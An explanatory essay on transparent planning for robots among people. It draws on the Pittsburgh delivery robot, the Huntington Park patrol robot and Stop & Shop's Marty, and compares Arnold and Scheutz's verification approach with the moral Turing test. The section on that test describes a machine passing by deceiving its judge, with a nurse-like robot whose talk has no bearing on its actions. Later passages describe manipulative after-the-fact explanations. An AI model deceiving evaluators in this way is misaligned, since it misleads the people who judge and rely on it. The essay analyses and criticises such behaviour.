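# Transparent robot planning in human-robot interaction, and why it may matter more than moral reasoning

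## Norms, plans and what it means for a robot to be transparent

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots communicate, work and move about in the same space. Much of it concerns planning, which is how a robot chooses a course of action towards a goal. A robot alone in a fenced-off cell plans mostly for efficiency and safety, but among people its plans must also take account of existing rules, such as giving way, keeping doorways clear and leaving other people's things alone. Research on transparent planning asks how the people around a robot can find out what it is doing and why, and how they can get it to do something else. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, of the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University, have made the fullest case that this transparency is a better standard for robots than skill at abstract moral reasoning.

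Such robots are now common in some cities. Moe and Andrews (2026), in *Make Room for Robots*, describe a security robot in a corporate lobby, a police robot in a subway station and a delivery robot in Chicago that made pedestrians duck out of its way. One of the better-documented conflicts between a robot of this kind and a passer-by happened in Pittsburgh in October 2019.

### The robot on the kerb ramp

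Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, was crossing the four lanes of Forbes Avenue in her power wheelchair while a knee-high Starship Technologies delivery robot stood motionless on the kerb ramp on the far side. In an essay excerpted by the National Center on Disability and Journalism (NCDJ, 2019), she wrote that the robot did not cross with the other pedestrians and did not move as the walk signal was ending. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the road. She got out by climbing the kerb beside the ramp, which jolts painfully and could have left her stuck halfway up.

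She posted about it on Twitter, and less than two hours later the university paused the tests, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). The next day Starship apologised. Its spokesman, Henry Harris-Burland, said the robots were meant to wait behind the ramp and blamed a mapping error at that intersection. By the evening Starship had reviewed the robot's camera footage and issued a second statement, without an apology. In it, Starship said that Ackerman had been able to travel past the robot "without stopping" (quoted in Moss, *Food robot testing has resumed*). Ackerman and Starship disagree about whether she had to stop, but Starship does not seem to have disputed where the robot stood, and it changed its map to leave more room.

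This encounter illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. A norm is a moral or social rule that people in a community follow and expect others to follow, such as keeping a kerb ramp clear. Ribino and Lodato, of the Italian research institute ICAR-CNR, stress that people regard this expectation as legitimate, which is why Ackerman had grounds to complain.

A plan is the course of action a robot chooses to reach its goal, in this case getting through the intersection. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions the robot goes through, such as rolling up to the corner, stopping on the ramp, waiting and crossing. A trajectory can also be hypothetical, and people who criticise a robot usually have a better one in mind, such as one where it stops on the flat pavement behind the ramp.

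Norm-governed planning means choosing a course of action by how well it meets both the task's goals and a set of norms. In an example from Ribino and Lodato, a robot has to collect a packet from a post office under norms that require it to greet people, apologise if it bumps into someone and give up its seat to the elderly. On the way it bumps into someone, so it adds an apology to its plan. At the post office it sits down on a free chair, then changes the plan again when an elderly person comes in, though its errand stays the same throughout. Engineers can write such norms in temporal logic, a formal notation for what must always or eventually happen, so that the planner works from the same rules that a person can read.

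Transparency is the degree to which the people affected by a robot can find out what it is doing, what it will do and why. Legibility and predictability are narrower, and concern what an observer can gather from the robot's behaviour or expect of it. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand the workings that actually produce that behaviour. On Forbes Avenue, part of the system was interpretable to Starship's staff, who could open the map, find what they took to be the fault and correct it within about a day. The robot was not transparent to Ackerman, who was in the road and could find out nothing. A lit sign reading "waiting to cross" would have made it more transparent to her without helping her understand its software.

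An explanation of why a robot acted as it did is faithful if it reports what determined the action, and unfaithful if it is a plausible story made up afterwards. Outsiders could not check Starship's explanation, a "mapping error", and it was incomplete, because a bad map accounts for where the robot stood but not for why it stayed there while pedestrians crossed. Perhaps the robot was waiting to cross Bigelow Boulevard, the other street at that corner, but the published reports are not enough to tell. Alisa Grishman, a wheelchair user who founded the group Access Mob Pittsburgh, described another case to TribLive, in which a Starship robot idled in a kerb ramp for three light cycles with her stuck behind it. A red light is unlikely to explain that wait.

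A justification is an explanation that names the norms or values the action upheld. An example is "I am waiting because pedestrians must not cross on red", which would have been little help to someone in the traffic. Ackerman needed revisability, the property that people's objections and corrections can change the norms or plan the robot acts on. Starship's service had some revisability, but only indirectly, through a tweet, a pause and a new map. Nothing in the reports suggests that it had any at the kerb. Girma (2020), who walks with a guide dog, describes a similar standoff with a delivery robot. She hoped that it would detect a pedestrian and roll away, but it stayed where it was.

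### Huntington Park and the grocery aisle

*Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) is the paper that sets out most directly what a robot among people should be able to tell them about itself. Pittsburgh is one of the three incidents it discusses. Its retellings are loose, and some of the errors bear on the argument. It describes Ackerman as "trapped on a street corner", but the danger was that she was in the street. It also describes the robot as designed to wait on the ramp, whereas Starship said it was designed not to. If Starship was right, the design already respected the norm and the robot violated it because of a faulty map, which is a different failure from never having considered wheelchairs.

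In the paper, the second incident involves a patrol robot on a "boardwalk" in "Santa Clarita" that advises residents not to litter. News reports place it in the car park of Salt Lake Park in Huntington Park, a suburb of Los Angeles. Knightscope, the robot's maker, confirms the park and dates the deployment to June 2019 in *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020). When a fight broke out, Cogo Guebara pressed the robot's emergency alert button several times. The robot told her to step out of the way and continued along its route, occasionally asking people to keep the park clean. According to Gizmodo's *Useless Police Robot Fails to Call For Help When Needed*, the button called Knightscope, not the police, who could not see the robot's video feeds either. About fifteen minutes after someone called 911, a woman with a bleeding cut on her head left on a stretcher. Business Insider reports that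 Guebara made the 911 call, while Gizmodo doesn't name the caller. Both outlets were relaying NBC News, so they are not independent sources.

Litter was at most a side task for the robot. It had "POLICE" written on its body, and Associated Press (2019) reported that the city was about to make it an official member of the force and that the department presented it as an extra set of eyes in places officers might not have time to patrol. Guebara's expectation was therefore reasonable, more so than the paper's version suggests.

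The third robot is Marty, a six-foot pillar with googly eyes that looks for spills in the aisles of Stop & Shop, an American supermarket chain. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, customers complained online that Marty crowded the aisles and made it hard to keep a safe distance from others. Daily Voice's *Stop & Shop Responds To Social Distancing Concerns About Marty The Robot* cites a post on Reddit and the company's reply. The evidence is the weakest of the three cases, since it consists of complaints, with no measurement of crowding and no report of harm. But the case is probably the most typical, because most friction with robots in public will be this minor. Stop & Shop kept Marty running and was still introducing it to stores in 2025, as Winchester News' *Marty the robot arrives in Winchester* (2025) shows.

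### Cause, purpose, norm and time

Arnold and colleagues conclude from these incidents and from the philosophy of explanation that a robot has to explain what caused its action, what purpose the action served and which norms applied to it. They add that the explanation has to come while it is still useful.

A causal account has to cover both the robot's internal processing and the picture of the world it was working from. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a robot that drops an object. Its gripper may have slipped, or it may have wrongly believed that the user told it to let go, and the two faults call for different repairs and different judgements. Predicting a robot's behaviour is not enough, because a correct prediction may not identify the cause. They borrow an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which a flagpole's height can be worked out from its shadow and the angle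 of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, a student who had watched the Starship robots for a week might have predicted that they would stop on ramps, without knowing whether the map, the sensors or the traffic light was responsible. A causal account of what happened on Forbes Avenue would have had to identify which was responsible, and whether the robot had registered a person in the road at all.

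In Huntington Park, the call failed to reach the police for a simple reason that nobody at the scene could see. The police chief explained in Business Insider that the department was still testing the robot and that its button called Knightscope's headquarters. Arnold and colleagues imagine the robot answering the question "Why won't you call the police?" by describing its general role, citing a rule that keeps it off the sand, and adding that only an authorised city official can redirect it. These are sensible things for a robot to be able to report, but none of them is why the call failed, which shows how easily a fluent answer can miss the cause.

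Marty's hazard announcements depend partly on a person whom shoppers never see. WBUR (2019) traced a photograph of a fallen price tag from the robot's camera to a worker hundreds of miles away, at a firm called TaskUs, who confirmed the hazard before Marty announced it. The notice on Marty's front, as printed in Jamaica Plain News (2019), describes it as "an autonomous robot" that reports hazards to store employees, and doesn't mention the remote worker.

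That notice does explain fairly well what Marty is for, which some shoppers needed to know because they thought it cleaned the floor. It may still have left out some functions. The Day's *What's the deal with Marty, the Stop & Shop robot?* recalls that a manager at the parent company said in 2017 that Marty could also spot empty shelves and check prices. Arnold and colleagues want a robot's immediate aim to be clear as well as its general purpose, because people plan their own movements around it. A shopper trying to keep two metres away from Marty needs to know which way it will turn, and learning that it looks for spills is little help with that. Similarly, it would have helped Ackerman to know, before she left the opposite kerb, that the robot was not going to move.

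The patrol robot's worst failure was in conveying its purpose. The word "POLICE" and the alert button together wrongly implied a direct line to officers. An honest statement of the robot's purpose had to include what it could not do. Arnold and colleagues ask for this when they say that a good explanation corrects a person who credits a robot with abilities it lacks.

Norms become relevant to explaining a robot's behavior when it breaks one or gives something up to follow one. In the paper's example, a robot with a low battery stays still because a child is standing in front of its charging station. An observer who isn't told about the child and the rule against running into people sees only a robot that has failed to recharge. Arnold and colleagues distinguish this kind of explanation from an excuse, because it describes how a norm figured in the decision without absolving the robot or its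 designers. Citing a norm that never guided the system is worse than saying nothing. They call lines such as "I'm just trying to help" "crass and manipulative" when nothing in the software corresponds to helping.

That test is stricter than it looks. The patrol robot recited a norm about litter that was addressed to the public and had no evident bearing on the robot's own route. In Marty's case, the norms around the robot changed when Stop & Shop introduced one-way aisles and occupancy limits, which put a slow robot in an aisle in breach of a norm. The company's spokeswoman, Maura O'Brien, defended Marty by telling Daily Voice that without it, employees would have to walk the aisles every hour and come into contact with customers. This is a respectable argument, but it was the company's. If Marty's loudspeaker had played it, the message would have been a rationalisation by the paper's standard,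 unless Marty's planner actually weighed contact between people against the room the robot took up, and no report suggests that it did.

Arnold and colleagues blame the Pittsburgh case on plans left implicit in a map, and think that an explicit norm against blocking people would have allowed the robot to adjust. This is only partly convincing, because a robot with an explicit rule about ramps still has to know where the ramps are. If it learns that from the same faulty map, it will block the same ramp. The explicit rule helps in two other ways. The robot can check its sensors for signs that it is breaking the rule, such as a wheelchair stopped in front of it. Critics can also cite the rule, and if the robot keeps breaking it, the company can no longer treat the matter as one bad intersection.

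The time available for an explanation varies and is often short. Ackerman had the last seconds of a walk signal, while Guebara had minutes. A shopper needs to get past Marty immediately, but could ask a manager later whether Marty should be in the aisle at all. Arnold and colleagues don't want constant narration, and they compare a robot steering down a corridor to people who pass each other without a word. A hospital delivery robot might need to say only "This is for the fourth floor." Much of what people needed in these incidents could have been provided with less effort, before any conversation. A label beside the patrol robot's button reading "Does not call 911" would probably have saved Guebara her several attempts. A label would not have helped Ackerman, because by the time the robot's behaviour mattered to her, the only useful response was for it to get off the ramp.

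### Who needs access, and what they can do with it

The same explanation will not suit everyone. The transparency standard from the IEEE, an engineering body, is IEEE 7001. It sets separate levels for different groups, and the three incidents show why a standard would do this.

A user gives the robot its task or relies on its service, like the student who orders food or the store employee whom Marty calls to a spill. Users can act directly on what they learn by rephrasing an instruction, no longer relying on the robot for something it does badly, or switching to another company. Their relationship with the company also gives their complaints some weight.

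A bystander is a person affected by the robot who neither owns nor operates it. Ackerman was one, and since Starship had not yet launched the service in Pittsburgh, so were most of the people its robots met. Bystanders have had no training, have agreed to nothing and may not know whose machine it is; the robots that Ackerman had seen over the summer were unmarked. They have few ways to use information and little time to act on it. They can move aside, choose another route, tell the robot to move (if it can take such a request) or give up on it and call 911. A bystander can also become a user, as Guebara did when she pressed the button, for as long as she believed that it worked.

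The operator, in these cases Starship, Knightscope or Stop & Shop with its remote contractor, runs the robot and can usually change it. Operators can halt a robot, redraw its map, rewrite its norms or put a person beside it, as Starship did when tests resumed under on-site and remote supervision. They need the most detail, and they generally have it. But ownership and control can be separate. Huntington Park's police leased the patrol robot and put their name on it, but the alarm calls went to the maker, which in effect also controlled the video.

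Afterwards, an investigator tries to establish what happened and who should answer for it. The investigator may be a regulator, a court, a university deciding whether to let tests continue, or a reporter. Investigators need records, and in Pittsburgh the decisive record belonged to one of the parties, Starship, which filmed the encounter, reviewed the footage itself and announced the result. The company may well have described the footage accurately, but readers of the student newspaper could only weigh its account against Ackerman's. Harris-Burland also did not answer TribLive's questions about how many complaints the company had received over access to pavements and how it assessed them. In Huntington Park, the city's records were easier to obtain. A collection of police files on MuckRock, a site that publishes government records, includes a staff report on the robot and a draft of the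 agreement with Knightscope. These might show what the city thought it was buying.

The groups also want different things from the robot, and more information does not resolve that conflict. In an earlier paper, *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz ask whose interests a robot serves when it deals with one person on behalf of another, and whether the person it deals with will come to see it as a tool of distant authorities "behind the code". Shoppers wanted space from Marty, and Stop & Shop wanted hourly hazard checks without sending staff down the aisles. A fully transparent Marty would have let both sides see that conflict clearly, but Stop & Shop would still have decided the outcome unless customers had some way to influence it.

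## Should a robot be judged by its planning or by its moral reasoning?

Ackerman, Guebara and the shoppers who met Marty had no need of a robot that could discuss ethics. They needed to find out what the machine in front of them was doing and to get it to do something else. Arnold and Scheutz were already arguing in 2016, before any of the three incidents, that people should judge robots on this kind of openness. The argument runs through several of their papers, and in outline it goes like this:

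1. A robot among people acts under their norms, so people will ask it, or its makers, to account for what it does.
2. They will want to know its aim, its reasons and its norms, and also what it would have done if things had been different.
3. Watching the robot doesn't settle these questions, because different decision processes can produce the same behaviour today and different behaviour tomorrow.
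4. An evaluator therefore has to examine the process that selects the action, which is only possible if the designers made it readable.
5. If that process works from explicit norms, people who object can point to the norm at fault and get it changed.
6. So an open decision process is a better standard for a robot than a talent for giving good moral answers.

The case for judging a robot by its planning depends mainly on the claim that behaviour is a poor guide to the process behind it. That claim is sound, but the conclusion is less secure, since a transparent process can still be a bad one. The case is also compatible with giving robots moral reasoning. Scheutz argues in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* that the only way to minimise the harm autonomous robots do, short of an unrealistic ban, is to build ones that can recognise and resolve morally charged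 situations. He and Arnold object to judging such a robot by people's reactions to its moral output without examining the process that produced it.

### The moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser described, with reservations, a moral version that restricts the conversation to morality. In another variant, the judge reads descriptions of what a person and a machine did and says which behaved less morally. Both versions appeal because nobody has to settle which ethical theory is right before testing a machine.

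In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) reject the test because it measures imitation, so a machine can do well by deceiving the judge. An elder-care robot might talk about medication like a conscientious nurse while the planner that decides what it hands out uses nothing it said. A machine can also pass with poor reasoning. If a robot refuses a patient's request for a painkiller, a judge who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the robot was waiting for the physician's approval or avoiding a trip to the cupboard.

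Judging a robot by how well it imitates people also holds it to a human standard, which it may be able to exceed. *Feats without Heroes* (2016), another Tufts paper, describes a robot mending a road when a child runs after a ball into the path of a car. People would call a human worker who stopped the car with her body a hero, though they might regret what she did if she had children. The robot has no family and feels no pain, so blocking the car, or detaching a limb and using it as a tool, might be the right thing for it to do. A judge looking for human-like conduct would not require this. Asking the judge which agent behaved less morally partly solves the problem, because an unusually good robot would pass, but a robot that did no more than the human would pass too.

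Arnold and Scheutz propose verification instead. The designer builds the robot so that its decisions come from explicitly represented norms, and an evaluator checks that this process reliably indicates how the robot will act. For the elder-care robot, the evaluator would find the rule about the physician's approval in the planner, check that it outranks the patient's request, and confirm that the robot follows it when a patient asks. They admit that this standard is challenging. Verification also wouldn't catch a faulty map like the one Starship blamed, so someone has to test the sensors and maps as well.

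*The Moral Turing Test* (2024) defends the test, arguing that passing it is good enough evidence that an artificial intelligence is acting morally. The argument has some force, because people judge one another mostly on conduct and conversation. But a person who talks sensibly about right and wrong has usually had an upbringing that makes their talk a fair guide to their conduct, and this may not be true of a machine built to talk sensibly. It is also possible to inspect a robot's internals, so an evaluator who could examine the planner needs a reason to rely on an interview instead.

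A recent experiment with Delphi, a language model trained to answer moral questions, gives some idea of how people respond to good moral answers on their own. Participants questioned Delphi, as a humanlike robot and as a web client, to assess its moral competence and trustworthiness. Both versions scored high for moral competence and perceived morality but fell short because they did not justify their decisions. Participants found them trustworthy but hesitated to rely on such systems in future.

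Arnold and Scheutz could take this as support for two reasons. People rated a system highly for moral competence even though it showed them no reasoning, which is the weakness Arnold and Scheutz see in the moral Turing test, and those ratings weren't enough to make people want to depend on it. But the experiment compared a robot with a web client, not answers with and without reasons, so it can't show that justifications would have removed people's hesitation. Experiments in which robots justify themselves test that more directly. Delphi also only answers questions, so it had no plan to disclose, and participants didn't have to share a space with it while it acted on its judgments.

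### What dilemmas leave out

Public discussion of machine ethics has often centred on dilemmas like those of the Moral Machine, an MIT website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should kill when it couldn't save everyone. *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (2020), which comes from outside the Tufts group, objects that such exercises collect intuitions about isolated machines in contrived scenarios and ignore the wider system of people and institutions. Arnold and Scheutz made a related complaint in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* (2017). They wrote that much research on human-robot interaction studied one person doing one task with one robot for a short time, and so missed a good deal of what is ethically at stake in daily contact, particularly touch and bodily presence, competing interests, and groups.

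Arnold and Scheutz illustrate touch with an imagined household robot playing a clapping game with a child. The child misses a beat and shoves the robot, and a parent yanks the child away. The robot detects the child's distress, puts a game on its chest screen and invites the child into its warm lap. Its designers also made it play the company's jingle during high fives. Nobody's life is at stake, and it would be hard to name a rule the robot broke. Yet it has come between a parent and child who had something to sort out, and it has attached a brand to a moment of affection. They cite early findings that robots are more persuasive in the room than on a screen, and that touching one can arouse people in ways they may not notice.

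The case about interests is set in a senior centre, where a resident has grown attached to a robot attendant and confides in it. Staff rely on the same robot to report signs of distress and enforce the rules, and the resident has been bringing in sugary food that the doctors and family have asked the centre to keep away. One evening the resident asks the robot to stay late and keep a health matter secret. Arnold and Scheutz doubt that any solution fully serves everyone, and suggest that the robot may do better to state the limits of its confidentiality, even if that disappoints the resident. Their case about groups involves a rescue team working after a flood, whose robot has information that contradicts its human teammates' reports. The robot has no rank, and the case raises the questions of when it should press the point and how the team's own deliberation would change if people started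 deferring to it.

The paper's scenarios are invented and meant as a programme for experiments, but they make a good case that dilemmas are a poor sample of what robots will face. Openness about the robot's plan would help a great deal in the senior centre, because the resident is about to disclose something on a false assumption. It would help less in the living room, since a child who has heard why the lap is warm will probably still want to sit in it. An open plan would let the parent see what the robot was trying to do and object, but someone would still have to work out whether a robot should be comforting a child at that moment.

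Another of the paper's examples suggests checking whether a design still works when the person it affects understands it. Yiannis Demiris worked with occupational therapists on a vehicle that doesn't steer a child patient around every obstacle, because the child is supposed to be learning to steer. The design goes against what the child wants at the time, but Arnold and Scheutz point out that the child could understand this and do just as well, or better. The jingle probably wouldn't work if its listener understood its purpose.

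### Learning values by watching people

A designer could have the machine learn human values from examples instead of writing norms down for it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward, a number that scores each step, and the machine learns by trial and error to maximise the total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark suggested this as a route to value alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people want. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that inverse reinforcement learning can't achieve value alignment alone.

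The paper begins with an agent in a toy shop that has 50 dollars and can buy a trinket or walk out with it without paying. The trinket costs 30 and is worth 60 to the agent, and the penalty for being caught stealing is 100. Ignoring a small charge for time spent in the shop, buying is worth 30 and stealing is worth 60 minus 100 times the chance of being caught, so stealing is worth more whenever that chance is below 30 per cent. A reinforcement learner will then learn to steal, and so will a second machine that learns by watching the first. The paper accepts that any system that learns from bad examples has this problem. The example also shows, more specifically, that a reward can be perfectly readable and fit in a few lines without marking theft as forbidden, since the shop's reward only includes a penalty for being caught.

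The next argument is mathematical and concerns norms that depend on what happened earlier. As an illustration (the paper uses letters instead of places), a hospital robot travels between a kitchen and a ward through one corridor. If it has come from the kitchen, it must go on to the ward, and if it has come from the ward, it must not go back there. Correct behaviour in the corridor therefore alternates. Suppose the robot's reward, R(s, a, s′), depends only on its present state s, its action a and the next state s′. By a standard theorem, for any such reward, some fixed policy, with one set action for each state, does at least as well as every other policy. But a fixed policy always does the same thing in the corridor, so it will break one of the norms. No reward of this form can therefore single out the alternating behaviour as best.

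The remedy is to include memory in the state, so that "in the corridor from the kitchen" and "in the corridor from the ward" count as different states. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that inverse reinforcement learning doesn't itself identify which parts of the past matter. If the state records the whole past, the robot never meets the same state twice and has nothing to generalise from. The result therefore shows that somebody, or some other process, has to supply the morally relevant distinctions, not that rewards can't express norms.

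They also argue that a machine that copies behaviour has no explanation for it. A robot asked why it is standing in line might say that this is what it learned "standing in line" means, that it wants a ticket, or that this is how a line works. Those answers refer to its training, its purpose and the norm, and a reward inferred from behaviour doesn't distinguish between them. Scheutz and Little make the same criticism of reinforcement learning in general, because such agents never abstract principles that they could reason with, weigh against each other or cite in a justification.

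Arnold and colleagues propose a hybrid in which the robot maximises reward among the options that best satisfy explicit norms. On a three-by-three grid with two goals, an agent under a norm against entering the nearer, higher-reward goal learns to walk to the other one. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes a later approach, "restraining bolts" that penalise a learning agent for violating norms. They can handle exceptions and conditional duties, but the earlier versions needed retraining whenever a norm changed and couldn't guarantee that the best policy would minimise violations. Retraining is a serious drawback if a bystander's objection is meant to change what the robot does.

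### Bad norms, and who ranks them

A robot can be entirely open about following a bad norm. A security robot that asked shabbily dressed people to leave a shopping centre, told them why, and showed the rule to anyone who asked would pass verification. Taylor Olson, of Northwestern University, argues more generally that systems that learn norms from the people around them end up with ethical ones only if they are lucky in what they are taught. He thinks designers should build in some basic moral norms as guard rails, so that these don't depend on such testimony at all, and that testers should measure how far a system relies on luck.

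The reply is that openness at least lets people find the bad norm. People can challenge the shopping centre's rule because it is written down, whereas a robot that had absorbed the same prejudice from security footage might apply it for years before anyone could prove it. This is a good reply if the people who see the rule dislike it and have some power over it, but it fails if the shop owners and most of the customers approve. Openness would then do little more than show the people being thrown out which rule was being used against them, and they would need Olson's guard rails as well.

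A related objection is that someone has to choose and rank the norms, and that doing so is ethical reasoning. *Feats without Heroes* concedes that its approach doesn't settle which norms a robot gets or how they rank, and leaves those questions to wider policy debate. One could answer that they belong there. If Stop & Shop had to publish how Marty's planner traded off hazard checks against room in the aisle, customers and staff could argue about it beforehand, which seems better than leaving the matter to a robot's judgement in the store.

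That works for conflicts that people foresee, but Scheutz's chapter describes one that they might not. A robot caring for an immobile patient at home must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication. The patient wakes in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller that the robot has good grounds to think harmless, but the wireless connection is down. The robot must immediately decide whether the rule or the patient's pain matters more, which is a moral decision even if it is called planning. Openness is still valuable here, because the supervisor can later examine the robot's moral reasoning and change how it ranks the two.

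### The letter and the spirit

Scheutz also explains why adding more rules won't be enough. Suppose a robot's rule tells it to do something that turns out to be wrong. The designer adds a list of impermissible actions for the robot to check. The robot may now do nothing, which can also be wrong, so the designer adds inaction to the list and tells the robot to take the best action that remains. Sometimes no action remains, and if the robot then chooses the one that scores highest by its own utility, it may commit the worse of two wrongs, because the scores don't measure how serious each wrong is. Designers will also fail to list some harms. In one of his examples, a robot vacuum cleaner starts up under a cat that has settled on it, and the cat sprains its ankle jumping off.

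A robot that follows a norm to the letter may do the wrong thing even when the norm covers the situation. In a version of the painkiller case in *Feats without Heroes*, a family emergency has called the physician away, and she will be back in two hours. She has said that an early dose would do no harm but hasn't authorised anyone to give it. The rule requiring her consent presumably exists to protect the patient, but here it leaves the patient writhing in pain. Arnold and Scheutz (2023) argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that rigid interpretation often misses a norm's spirit, that techniques which only learn from data don't capture it either, and that a robot will need to combine common-sense inference with learning. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, gives the example of Google Assistant, which doesn't know that it shouldn't tell him the weather while he is asleep, or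 why. He concludes that artificial agents have to be able to learn and reason about norms themselves.

This objection does the most damage to a simple version of the case for openness, because making a robot easy to verify conflicts with letting it serve the purpose of its rules. A robot is easiest to verify when it follows its rules literally. If it may depart from a rule to serve a purpose, an evaluator has to check how it infers purposes, and a patient or supervisor can no longer tell what it will do by reading the rule. Designers can reduce the conflict by recording each rule's purpose beside it and having the robot announce any departure. In the painkiller case, the robot could say that the rule forbids the dose, that the physician thinks the dose harmless, and that it is trying to reach her, which would be honest and quite useful to a nurse. But if the physician can't be reached, either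 the patient still waits two hours or the robot still breaks the rule, and transparency doesn't determine which is better.

### Justified without an explanation

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) raise a different challenge in *Justifiability and AI*, arguing that people can trust a system without any explanation of how it works, so long as it is reliable and its use is justifiable. They distinguish the motivating reason for an action, which moved the agent, from the normative reason, which makes the action right. Explaining a decision requires the motivating reason, while justifying it requires only the normative one. Their sense of "justification" is therefore wider than an explanation that names the norms an action upheld, since the reasons needn't have played any part in the decision. Their example is paracetamol, which doctors and patients trust because of clinical trials and the institutions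 behind them, even though researchers still don't fully know how it relieves pain.

Babic and colleagues also deny that understanding is enough for trust. A simple, fully transparent algorithm might allocate donor organs on sensible grounds, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Anyone who understood it would trust it less. They also strongly criticise the usual methods of explaining opaque models after the fact. One of these, LIME, fits a simple linear model around a single decision, such as refusing Steve a loan, and reports which factors mattered in the simple model. The same factors may carry different weights in Stacey's case, because a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere. Babic and colleagues regard the resulting explanation as a rationalisation.

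They and the Tufts group agree on that last point, since Arnold and colleagues also condemn explanations that don't report what determined the action. The red sports car example is weaker evidence against openness than it looks, because transparency worked as it should by letting people discover that the algorithm didn't deserve their trust. The paracetamol argument is harder to answer, and for some robots it may be right. If a hospital robot had delivered medicines correctly throughout a long, well-run trial, most patients could reasonably do without an explanation of its planner.

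But a drug trial supports trust because the drug will keep working in much the same way in similar patients. A pavement robot keeps encountering new corners and new people, and nothing in the reports from Pittsburgh suggests that Starship's robots had been through a comparable trial. Babic and colleagues' most promising account of justifiability also concerns how a system's expected benefits and harms are distributed among people. Even if Starship could show that this distribution was fair, that wouldn't have helped Ackerman tell whether the robot on the ramp was about to move. This kind of justification also has to come from the company, as Stop & Shop's defence of Marty did, because the robot's planner may not have used those reasons.

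### Whether to build moral machines at all

The case for openness assumes that robots will make decisions with moral content. Others argue that no one should build machines to do that. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, by van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), is the best-known statement of this view. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about moral situations, beyond matters of safety and security, without real-time human input. They examine the usual reasons for making one, including that such robots are inevitable, would prevent harm and misuse, are needed for the public to trust robots, and could reason about morality better than people do. They find these reasons inadequate, place the burden of proof on machine ethicists, and want commercial development to stop until someone meets it.

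In a joint reply by machine ethicists and commentators, Byford, Fossa and colleagues (2019) distinguish implicitly ethical machines, which are designed to avoid unethical consequences, from explicitly ethical ones, which are designed to behave ethically. In *Making moral machines*, Formosa and Ryan review the arguments on both sides and conclude that there are strong reasons to continue the work responsibly. Scheutz's position implies that declining to give robots moral competence won't keep them out of morally charged situations, because they already harm people and animals in situations their designers didn't imagine.

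That answer is only half convincing. The vacuum cleaner with the cat on it needed a sensor that detects cats, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept as a safety feature. Their definition of a moral agent also leaves out most of what people wanted from the robots in Pittsburgh, Huntington Park and Stop & Shop. A robot hardly counts as a moral agent in their sense if it keeps off kerb ramps, signals which way it is going and moves when asked, though it does if it decides whether pain outweighs a medication rule. A builder who takes their argument seriously could make the first kind of robot as transparent as possible, and either keep the second kind out of the patient's home or put a person in the loop who can always be reached.

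### Three senses of "matters more"

The arguments support treating openness about planning as more urgent than moral reasoning for the delivery, patrol and shop robots now in public places. In the three incidents cited as evidence, the failures concerned where the robots were, what they were there to do and how they responded, and better ethical theory would have fixed none of them. However, Arnold and colleagues chose these incidents to make their point, and better maps or a working alarm line would have helped as much as better explanations. For robots that handle medicines or hear confidences, openness and moral reasoning are about equally urgent.

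The claim that transparent planning may matter more than moral reasoning could also mean that transparency is easier to test, and this reading has the best support. An evaluator can check whether a norm is in the planner, whether changing it changes the robot's behaviour, and whether the robot's explanation matches the actual cause. There is no similar test for skill in moral reasoning, because experts disagree about the right answers and a robot that performs well may only be imitating. The advantage depends on the planner having readable norms, and it shrinks as the robot gets more freedom to interpret them. There is also some risk that evaluators will test only what is easy to test.

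The arguments don't show that openness is more fundamental than moral reasoning. People need openness to correct a robot's norms, but it isn't enough to determine which norms need correcting, as the examples of the security robot and the red sports car show. The case for openness also rests on a moral idea, that a robot's makers owe an explanation to the people it obstructs, watches or touches. Arnold and colleagues don't really claim otherwise. They write that demanding accessible ethical reasoning from a system is "not merely a matter of transparency", because the robot also has to act well when the people around it want different things.

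## Writing norms that people can read and the planner obeys

The verification that Arnold and Scheutz propose depends on norms that people can read and that the planner uses. Rules in a company handbook don't meet this requirement because they have no effect on the robot, and neither do tendencies in a trained network, because nobody can read them. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, describe a planner whose norms are both readable and used, though so far only for a simulated robot in a very small shop. The example is small enough to check by hand, so it is a good way to learn how such planners work and where they fail.

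### What a norm has to carry

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) ties each norm to a particular context and distinguishes norms from habits because people demand that others follow norms. Many people put milk in their coffee without expecting others to do the same, but they do expect others to queue for coffee.

A robot therefore has to store, along with each action, whether the norm prescribes, prohibits or permits it, and where the norm applies. The norm "keep quiet", for example, needs the qualifier "in the library". When Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions held in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95 per cent of the norms they mentioned applied to only one scene.

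The robot also needs a measure of how strong each norm is, because norms conflict, and a robot that has to break one should break the weaker. English has words for different strengths, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" and from "suggested" to "required", and people largely agree on their order. Malle and colleagues describe a numerical scale, with 0 for prohibited, 0.5 for optional and 1 for prescribed, and a confidence interval around the number to reflect how widely the community follows the norm. Strength and prevalence usually go together but can differ, for example when people still demand something that many of them have stopped doing.

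Finally, the norms need links to one another. Malle and colleagues think that people store norms in networks, with the strong or widely shared ones at the centre, so that recognising a library brings to mind "be quiet" and the norms linked to it. Their evidence is preliminary, and they say little is known about how these networks are organised. But a robot needs some structure like this because checking every action it considers against every norm could quickly become unmanageable.

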